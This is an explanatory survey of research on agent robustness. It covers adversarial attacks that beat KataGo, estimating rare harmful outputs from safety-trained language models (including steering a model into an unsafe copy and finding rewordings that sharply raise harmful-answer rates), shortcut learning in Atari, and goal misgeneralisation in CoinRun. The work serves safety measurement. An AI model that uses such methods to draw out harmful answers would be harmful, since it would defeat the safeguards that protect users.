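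The board game Go is a well-studied case. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by surrounding it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play, plays far better than any human. It chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

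Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These opponents played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had no access to its weights. The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo against premature passing, and this opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

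They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3% of games. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

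The opponent loses to human amateurs, so KataGo's strength against professionals didn't mean that it could beat every weaker player. A human expert learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

#### What retraining fixed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original opponent. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 version of KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that opponent without search. Wang and colleagues found that it won all 50 games with 32 visits.

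A robustness test that used only games against the original opponent would therefore have made the problem look almost solved. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against retrained versions of KataGo, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The second was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses.

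| Program under attack | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last opponent from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
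| Vision transformer | Original opponent after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. A person who knows the original trick can handle these variations easily, but the retrained networks didn't generalise from one to the next. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may gain little from exploring such positions.

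The defences did provide some protection. *Beyond the Board*, research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The newly trained opponent that won 81% against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computing power it takes to train a successful opponent, which can show progress even when an attack still exists. The defences were weak by this measure too, since several attacks took only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat.

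These win rates do not measure how often the programs fail in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weaknesses before their work, although players had been using KataGo since 2019. Ring attacks may hardly matter to someone who uses it to analyse normal games. But once the method was public, other people used it against several top Go programs. Dangerous positions could then become more common without any change in the programs, and nobody could have predicted that from earlier self-play games, however many were played.

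### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The gap in scale between testing and use is especially large for language models. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. A test with 1,000 requests would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing one.

Developers can estimate rates of behaviour from realistic requests when the behaviour is common enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this with samples of real traffic for three OpenAI models. Over 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can correlate this well and still all be too high or too low by the same factor, so the result is stronger evidence about relative rates than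 about exact ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also loses resolution when events become rare enough.

#### Extending the tail

A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability p that a request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a p of 0.001. Much of the danger in use comes from the riskiest requests, so the researchers forecast the highest p in a much larger set of requests than they tested.

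They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises, once scores are high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, they extend the line to the score that only one request in 90,000 should exceed.

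In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes tested. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

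A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests are in the test set. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because sampling enough answers to measure the real probability took a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and did not study what happens when users change their requests, as people trying to get around a model's safeguards are likely to do.

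#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation needed to measure p for a given request. To show why a single answer isn't enough, they first gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they compared one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

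| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking can also change with the number of samples. The Llama model in the table at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than the Qwen model, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more. An agent's repeated runs of one task vary in a similar way to a model's repeated answers to one request.

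To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 50 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one fiftieth. Uesato and colleagues also used a less safe version of the system to find failures and then corrected for the oversampling, but they changed which starting situations they sampled, while Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and change which answers they sample.

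The method's estimates broadly matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate the probability of harmful answers that occur around once in 10,000 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including one. However, it requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered single requests, not longer conversations or agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies the same fixed-input problem for language models that act as agents.

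A precise estimate of the risk from one request may not hold for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when the wording changed to "belittle". The researchers then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. But they had split a single collection at random, so this result, like that of Jones and colleagues, doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold if people made different kinds of requests.

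Scoring these estimators by their error on a logarithmic scale can fail, because random sampling often estimates the probability of a rare event as exactly zero, which makes the error infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that stays finite in this case and lets evaluators choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

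## Situations the agent never met in training, and what it costs to add them

An agent practises only in the situations it reaches, and its own actions largely determine which ones it reaches. Early in training, it acts more or less at random and reaches many different situations. Once it finds a reliable way to earn reward, it keeps repeating it, so nearly all its later practice follows the same path. The agent can fail every time in a situation off that path, even if the situation is easy to handle and common in deployment.

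State coverage is the share of possible situations that an agent met during training. An agent with low coverage can earn a high validation reward and still fail simple robustness tests. The obvious remedy is to train it in the missing situations. When Knott's team did this by varying the starting situations, robustness scores rose but validation reward stayed level or fell. Later experiments suggest that a drop in validation reward is unavoidable only in some tasks.

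### How success narrows practice

Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, and r(s) the average reward for what it does there. Its average reward per time step is then

Σ d(s) · r(s)

Whoever assembled the validation set determined the weights p(c) in the formula for validation reward. Here the weights d(s) depend partly on the policy. If the policy never enters a state, d(s) is zero, so its behaviour in that state doesn't affect the reward and training does nothing to improve that behaviour. Validation won't reveal the problem either, unless it starts the agent somewhere new or pairs it with a partner that takes it off its usual path. The network may still act sensibly there if the state resembles familiar ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

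Knott and colleagues proposed this mechanism as a hypothesis. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tested it in *OvercookedV2* (2025) and illustrate it with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is on and guesses the animal. The pair earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

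Bob could always win by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, whichever button Alice presses. But if Alice settles on one of ten buttons, Bob sees only two of the 20 bulbs and can get a perfect score by memorising them. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair did well together, but the players failed with partners from other pairs because they had learned particular buttons. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice, so the wider coverage didn't lower his score.

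Something similar happens in Overcooked, where Knott's team had seen agents fail because of stray dishes. Gessler and colleagues saw the same with agents from the 2019 study in Cramped Room, the simplest of the original kitchens. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could still do every step of making a soup.

### Adding the missing situations

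Cross-play can expose such failures using few resources. Researchers train several agents separately by self-play, then pair each with the others. The difference between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores is called the self-play–cross-play gap. A gap can arise because the agents have never met the situations an unfamiliar partner creates, or because they have learned incompatible conventions, like two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road.

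To separate these causes, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of the five original Overcooked kitchens, then ten more with extra starting states. Before each round of training, they let every pair of agents in the second group play together and saved every tenth state. During the round, each agent still played only with itself, but its episodes started from randomly chosen saved states. They ran ten rounds, using the same total number of training steps as for the ordinary agents.

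| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, added states | Cross-play, added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The ordinary Coordination Ring agents averaged 214 in self-play but only 96 with unfamiliar partners, a drop that self-play alone would not have revealed. Some of the unfamiliar pairings did as well as agents playing with their own copies, but many delivered very little. After training with added states, no pairing failed completely in any kitchen.

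With the added states, self-play reward fell by no more than one point in any kitchen, and it rose by 55 points in Coordination Ring and 21 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, about half the agents scored much as before, while some found more efficient strategies that scored around 300 points. Starting from unfamiliar states may have helped them discover strategies they would not have reached from the usual start.

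Adding the states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, but only reduced it from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues nevertheless say that the gap nearly closes in every kitchen. Part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit exists because self-play also improved. Low coverage therefore accounts for much of the original problem, but perhaps not all of it.

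The added states also came from games between the same agents that later met in cross-play. This made the experiment a good test of whether missing situations caused the failures, because it gave the agents the situations they would need. It is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a person or a very different program. All ten agents drew their starting states from a common pool, which could also have made their habits more alike. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of better coverage.

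### Why the 2021 result was different

Unlike some of Knott's agents, Gessler's did not lose reward in the five original kitchens. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

| | Knott and colleagues | Gessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in training | Clones of human players, or planners | A copy of the agent |
| Source of the added states | Games between two people | Games between trained agents |
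| Partners when measuring reward | 20 partner models not used in training | The agent's own copy, or the other nine agents |

Knott's validation reward is closer to cross-play than to self-play because the partners are new to the agent. The two studies' results also differ most on cross-play, which Gessler's added states raised by 55 to 102 points in the three kitchens that had a large gap. One likely reason is that Gessler's states matched the later test, whereas situations from games between two people may seldom arise when an agent plays with a clone or a planner. Practice in those situations would then help with unit tests but add little to the reward. The studies also used mostly different kitchens, so it's unclear which of these differences mattered.

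### Where coverage is not enough

In the original kitchens, both cooks can see everything, so they rarely need to communicate. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make, and delivering the wrong soup carries a 20-point penalty. Two agents that train together can invent a private signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. An agent that didn't train with them won't know what the signal means, no matter how many kitchen situations it has practised in.

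Adding states helped much less in these kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Simple, ordinary agents averaged 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, while those trained with added states averaged 156 and −17. The biggest improvement was in Demo Cook Simple, where a cook can infer the recipe by watching which ingredients its partner uses. Cross-play there rose from 36 to 112, which was still below the self-play score of 170.

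In one kitchen, Test Time Wide, self-play reward fell from 194 to 137, while cross-play reward improved only from −30 to −12. The standard deviation of the self-play scores rose from 12 to 82, so the lower average may come from a few agents that learned badly. Extra coverage can therefore lower ordinary reward even in self-play. Ten agents are too few, however, to measure precisely an effect that varies so much between agents.

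### Why adding situations can lower the average

The simplest explanation for lower reward in ordinary situations is that the agent had less practice in them. If an agent trains for 30 million steps and half go to unusual situations, only 15 million are left for ordinary ones. A small network may also be unable to represent good behaviour in both. Knott's team suspected such limits when large populations of planners failed to help. A developer can check by using a larger network or training for longer. If ordinary reward recovers, the loss was not inherent in the task.

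Varied training can also make good behaviour harder to find. The agent receives less consistent feedback, and it may settle on a cautious strategy that works tolerably everywhere before it finds a better one. More training won't necessarily change that. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports a case in which chance affected the result in this way. The researchers encouraged an agent to act more randomly during training to make it more robust. When they encouraged this strongly enough, the same procedure led to two different outcomes in different runs.

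Sometimes, though, no single policy is best for both usual and unusual conditions. For example, a robot may have to choose between a cliff path and an inland path before it knows how windy it will be.

| Policy | Reward in calm weather | Reward in strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the cliff path | 100 | 20 |
| Always take the inland path | 90 | 90 |
| Choose either path with equal probability | 95 | 55 |

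If the robot takes the cliff path with probability q, it earns 90 + 10q on average in calm weather and 90 − 70q in strong wind. For every point it gains in calm weather, it loses seven in strong wind. A larger network or longer training can't change that. The cliff path is the better choice if strong wind occurs less than 12.5% of the time. At 12.5%, it earns an average of 100 − 80 × 0.125 = 90, the same as the other path.

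A wind sensor would remove the conflict. The robot could take the cliff path in calm weather for a reward of 100 and the inland path in wind for 90. Whether an agent must give up some reward to be robust therefore depends partly on what it can observe. In Overcooked, memory of a partner's earlier moves can serve the same purpose as the sensor.

The OvercookedV2 kitchens contain a similar conflict. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, a cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, but takes a small penalty for doing so. Partners who trained together do better with a private signal that carries no penalty, but a stranger can understand only the button. Gessler and colleagues also tried other-play, which swaps the ingredients' roles during training so that the agents can't rely on an arbitrary choice between them. In Grounded Coordination Simple, agents trained with other-play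 scored 32 points lower than ordinary agents in self-play and 59 points higher in cross-play. Their cross-play average was still only 4 points, so they had given up a convention that worked without finding a good replacement.

### Usual return and worst-case return

Robust reinforcement learning studies this trade-off directly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy's usual return, J, with its worst-case return, J(wc), which it earns when an adversary alters its observations as harmfully as possible within a fixed limit. A common training method minimises

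ordinary loss + λ · robustness loss

The weight λ sets the balance between usual return and robustness. When λ is zero, training ignores robustness. As λ rises, the agent gives up more of its usual return if the two conflict. Developers generally try several values and keep one fixed throughout training.

One robustness loss penalises a policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. The justification is a limit on how much return the adversary can take away:

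J − J(wc) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · D

R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. D is the average amount by which the adversary can shift the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is small, the two returns must be close.

This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier in front of D is 20,000R. The return lies between −100R and 100R, so the guarantee is informative only when D is below 0.01. Making D small can also do harm. A policy that ignores its observations has a D of zero, so the adversary can't lower its return, but the policy can't respond to anything that happens.

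Andam and colleagues propose setting a minimum for worst-case return and maximising usual return above it. Their method raises λ during training when the policy's worst-case return is below the minimum and lowers it otherwise. In the cliff example, a developer might require at least 60 points in strong wind. The robot could then take the cliff path up to 43% of the time and would earn about 94 points in calm weather. The developer still has to choose the minimum, but a minimum return is easier to discuss than a value of λ.

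When disturbances are small enough, a developer may be able to get close to the best possible worst-case reward without giving up any reward in usual conditions. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that at least one of the policies that are best in usual conditions comes within a margin of that worst-case optimum, and that the margin is proportional to the size of the disturbance. But the proof doesn't cover every such policy, and others with the same usual reward may do much worse under disturbance.

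Experiments with larger disturbances have found real losses in undisturbed return. In *Viability of Future Actions*, return in undisturbed simulations fell as policies became more robust. One agent, a hopping robot, learned to take smaller hops that were harder to upset but brought less reward. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compared ways of training an agent with help from an existing controller. In the Plane3DCircle task, the method with the lowest return in normal conditions was the only one whose return stayed positive when researchers disturbed the controller's actions or the agent's observations after training. Another robustness test, which gave the agents a badly tuned controller during training, did not reveal this difference.

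The trade-off can also involve something the main score doesn't measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared four learned controllers with a conventional one. With added noise and disturbances, tracking error rose by between 7.6% and 10.5%. The conventional controller still tracked its target best, but its control effort rose from 15.18 to 19.6 on the study's scale. TD3, one of the learned controllers, needed only 5.9 and moved more smoothly. An engineer concerned about wear on the machine might therefore choose TD3 despite its larger error.

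### Training with more varied partners

An agent that works with others can also reach new states through new partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, researchers train several agents by self-play, save versions of them at different stages, and then train a new agent with all of these as partners. The new agent meets both skilled and unskilled teammates, but the method can lower ordinary reward.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, developed an alternative. They block a state that occurred earlier in training by penalizing partners that come near it, with a larger penalty the closer they get. A partner that would normally walk past the onions on the left might learn to go round on the right. Blocking different states produces partners with different habits. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with itself. It receives the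 ordinary reward and isn't told which state is blocked.

The researchers trained ten agents per method in each kitchen. Each cell in the table gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
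| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play almost eliminated the gap, but its self-play scores were between 29 and 128 points lower than those of ordinary training. State blocking lowered the self-play score by only 7 points in Forced Coordination and raised it in the other three kitchens. It also had the best cross-play scores in all four. It used the same number of training steps as ordinary self-play, but training took 58% longer. Much of the drop in self-play score under Fictitious Co-Play was therefore avoidable in these kitchens.

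Like the generalisation gap, this gap can be small because an agent does badly everywhere. In Forced Coordination, another population method in the study, which rewards partners for behaving differently from one another, scored only 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. Its gap was smaller than state blocking's, but its scores were far lower.

If a partner is blocked from a state it needs, such as the spot where it picks up a plate, it becomes a poor teammate and the main agent learns little from it. The method therefore blocks such states less often as training goes on. When Kang and colleagues chose blocked states purely at random, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. The score fell to 69 when the main agent trained only with the penalised partners and never with itself.

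State blocking's lead may come partly from tuning, since the researchers chose its settings separately for each kitchen by comparing results there. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 138 in cross-play in Gessler's experiment but only 10 in Kang's. The layout was the same, so scores must depend heavily on details such as the network and the training set-up.

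Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with the agents. State blocking produced the highest scores in all five original kitchens. Its teams averaged 2.9 soups per one-minute game across those kitchens, compared with 1.2 for ordinary self-play. A method that mixes random actions into the partner's behaviour came close at 2.6, although its cross-play scores were poor in several kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play had better cross-play scores than that method in all five kitchens, but its teams delivered only 1.4 soups with people. Cross-play between agents trained by the same method therefore did not reliably predict which agents would work best with humans.

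#### Partners written by a language model

Adding partners doesn't help much if they all behave alike. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) examined agents that had learned Overcooked by self-play from different random seeds. Nearly all of them spent most of their time on onions and very little on dishes or finished soup. An agent that trained with these partners never had to load onions itself. When it met a partner that only fetched dishes and served soup, nobody filled the pot, and the team scored zero.

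The paper's own method prompts a language model to describe different ways of playing and then to write a program for each one. A second model checks recordings of each program to see whether it behaves as described. If it doesn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The finished programs become training partners.

The researchers varied the number of distinct training partners from one to eight while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every agent trained with one or two partners failed completely with at least one of four unfamiliar test partners. With three or more training partners, the average score with the worst test partner rose, reaching at most 39. Average reward over all four test partners also increased, but gained little beyond four training partners.

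Teiletche and colleagues also compared their method with CoMeDi, which builds a population by training each new partner to play well with itself but badly with the existing ones. CoMeDi's agents averaged 313 points with their training partners and 86 with the test partners. Agents trained with the generated partners averaged 212 with their training partners and 121 with the test partners. CoMeDi would have looked better if judged by reward with training partners, although the comparison isn't quite fair because each method had its own training partners and some may have been easier to play with.

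| Test partner | Trained with generated partners | Trained with CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves soup | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves soup | 53 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 86 |

The difference in average test reward is also uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. The difference depends heavily on the partner that loads onions and starts the pot. Without that partner, CoMeDi would lead by about 88 points to 47. The four test partners were simple programs with fixed roles, and the researchers did not test with people, so it is unclear which of them human players would most resemble.

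## Agents that earn the same reward for different reasons

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch the box with a red label, and in every training and validation episode that box is also the largest. A policy that picks the box with the red label and a policy that picks the largest box both fetch the right one every time, although the second relies on a shortcut. Extra training situations correct an agent that relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to the wrong choice in some of them.

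If R₁(c) and R₂(c) are the average rewards of the two policies in situation c, their validation rewards differ by

V₁ − V₂ = Σ p(c) · [R₁(c) − R₂(c)]

The bracket is zero for every situation in the validation set, so the difference is zero however often each situation occurs. Running more episodes would eventually expose an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, but it would never distinguish these two policies. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to put a small box with a red label next to a large box without one.

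### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other, and the first to 21 points wins. The computer opponent follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can line up its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

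In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) credit Delfosse and colleagues (2024) with discovering that agents learn to read the opponent's paddle. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice, had been misleading. They marked the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be using everything that mattered, but they don't show how the network uses each object.

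To expose the shortcut, Blüml and colleagues freeze the cue, the opponent's paddle, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory to detect this, then overwrites the paddle's vertical position with its previous value. The agent still has to hit the same ball. If anything, the game should be easier, because the opponent doesn't start moving until the agent has returned the ball.

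The researchers tried this on six reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the screen image. Scores are the player's points minus the opponent's and range from −21 to 21.

| Player | Original game | Opponent's paddle freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |
| People, after brief practice | −15 | −12 |

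Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly when the paddle was frozen. IMPALA still won, and its drop from 9 to 6 is small enough to be chance. A developer choosing by the original score would have ranked it fifth.

### Easier versions of Atari games

The frozen paddle is one of more than 220 variations in HackAtari, a collection that Blüml and colleagues built for over 30 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations work by changing values in memory during play. Some change colours, while others remove dangers or hold moving objects still. The researchers intended most of them to be easier than the original games, or at least no harder.

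The researchers used 32 variations of 17 games to test agents that had been trained only on the originals. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten with each of three random seeds. They discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averaged the rest. This stops a few lucky episodes from dominating the result, but it also removes the worst episodes, so the averages don't show rare failures.

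Scores in different games have different scales, and an alteration can change how many points a player gets by luck. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of a player that moves at random:

change = [(M′ − Z′) − (M − Z)] / |M − Z|

M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and Z and Z′ are the random player's scores in those games. In *Pong*, DQN scored 39.6 points above random in the original game and 5.6 above random with the frozen paddle, a drop of 86%. IMPALA's margin over random fell by 10%. Subtracting the random player's score matters in games such as *Asterix*, where the alteration raised that score from 219 to 2,063.

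Every algorithm's performance fell when averaged over all the variations. A comparison with people used 15 games, with one variation each. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten of them, and the other algorithms that work from the screen image generally lost more. But some variations helped the agents. When the flying enemies in *Star Gunner* stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031.

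The human study had 128 participants, recruited online, although another passage of the paper gives 134. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Each cell below lists the score on the original game first.

| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
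| *Freeway*: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Boxing*: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Frostbite*: ice blocks stay in place | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *River Raid*: shooting is restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

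People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the alteration added police cars but also raised the reward for a robbery, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some games had as few as eight participants, so many of the gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and altered scores overlap in nine games, including *Pong*. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice could also have raised their scores.

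Even so, the agents' results are hard to explain by difficulty. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, people's scores doubled when the cars stopped, but DQN's score fell from 27 to zero.

### Why an easier task is better evidence

An agent can do worse in a harder version of a game for at least two reasons. It may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, or it may have understood the game properly but lacked the skill for the harder version. Most earlier robustness tests for Atari agents made games harder or more complex, so they couldn't distinguish between these reasons. If an agent does worse in an easier version, added difficulty can't be the reason.

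A third possible explanation is that the altered screen looks unfamiliar. A network can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs even if it didn't rely on any particular cue, which is similar to the problem of unvisited states. In that case, the drop shows that the agent is brittle but not why.

Altering something else by a similar amount can help identify the cause. In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured blocks. Painting all the blocks red left PPO's score about the same, at 413, but painting the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. Both versions have new colours, so novelty alone can't explain the difference, and PPO must depend on the colour of the paddle or ball. The *Pong* test is also informative because it changes only the suspected cue.

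A single alteration is a poor basis for ranking agents, because two similar alterations can rank them in opposite orders. HackAtari has two versions of *Freeway* with every car stopped, one of which is labelled "edge". PPO scored 8 in the ordinary stopped-car version and 39 in the edge version, while IMPALA scored 35 and 11 respectively.

Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, or a simplified image of them, were more robust than agents that receive raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. In *Pong*, ordinary PPO fell to −15 with the frozen paddle, while two versions of PPO that received only the outlines or positions of objects still won by 12 points. SCoBots, which choose actions through decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in these agents, and some scored low to begin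 with. Two of them kept the same *Breakout* scores, only 38 and 21, after the paddle and ball turned red.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that details of IMPALA's training explain why it held up better than the other pixel-based agents. But IMPALA also used a more complex network than most of the others, and the study didn't vary the training details and the network one at a time.

### The coin at the end of the level

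An earlier experiment used CoinRun, a Procgen game with a more obvious goal. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Every level is different, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues the wrong target. It contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Both failures produce a low reward, so the reward alone isn't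 enough to tell them apart.

They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a recorded path. One is that the policy was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it had no goal. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent's reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid world as negative logarithms, so a lower score means the path is more likely. A policy that walked to the goal's old location scored 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the other. A policy that had memorised one route and then got lost scored 72 and 69, which slightly favours the explanation with no goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

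The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply going right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and carried on to the right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. So the original levels could not show whether the target was the coin, the wall or the right-hand direction.

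#### How much variety it took

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Yet with the same 2% in validation, average reward would barely differ between an agent that seeks the coin and one that ignores it. An agent that always gets the coin would average 10 points. An agent that ignores the coin but bumps into it in 55% of the levels where it has moved would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91.

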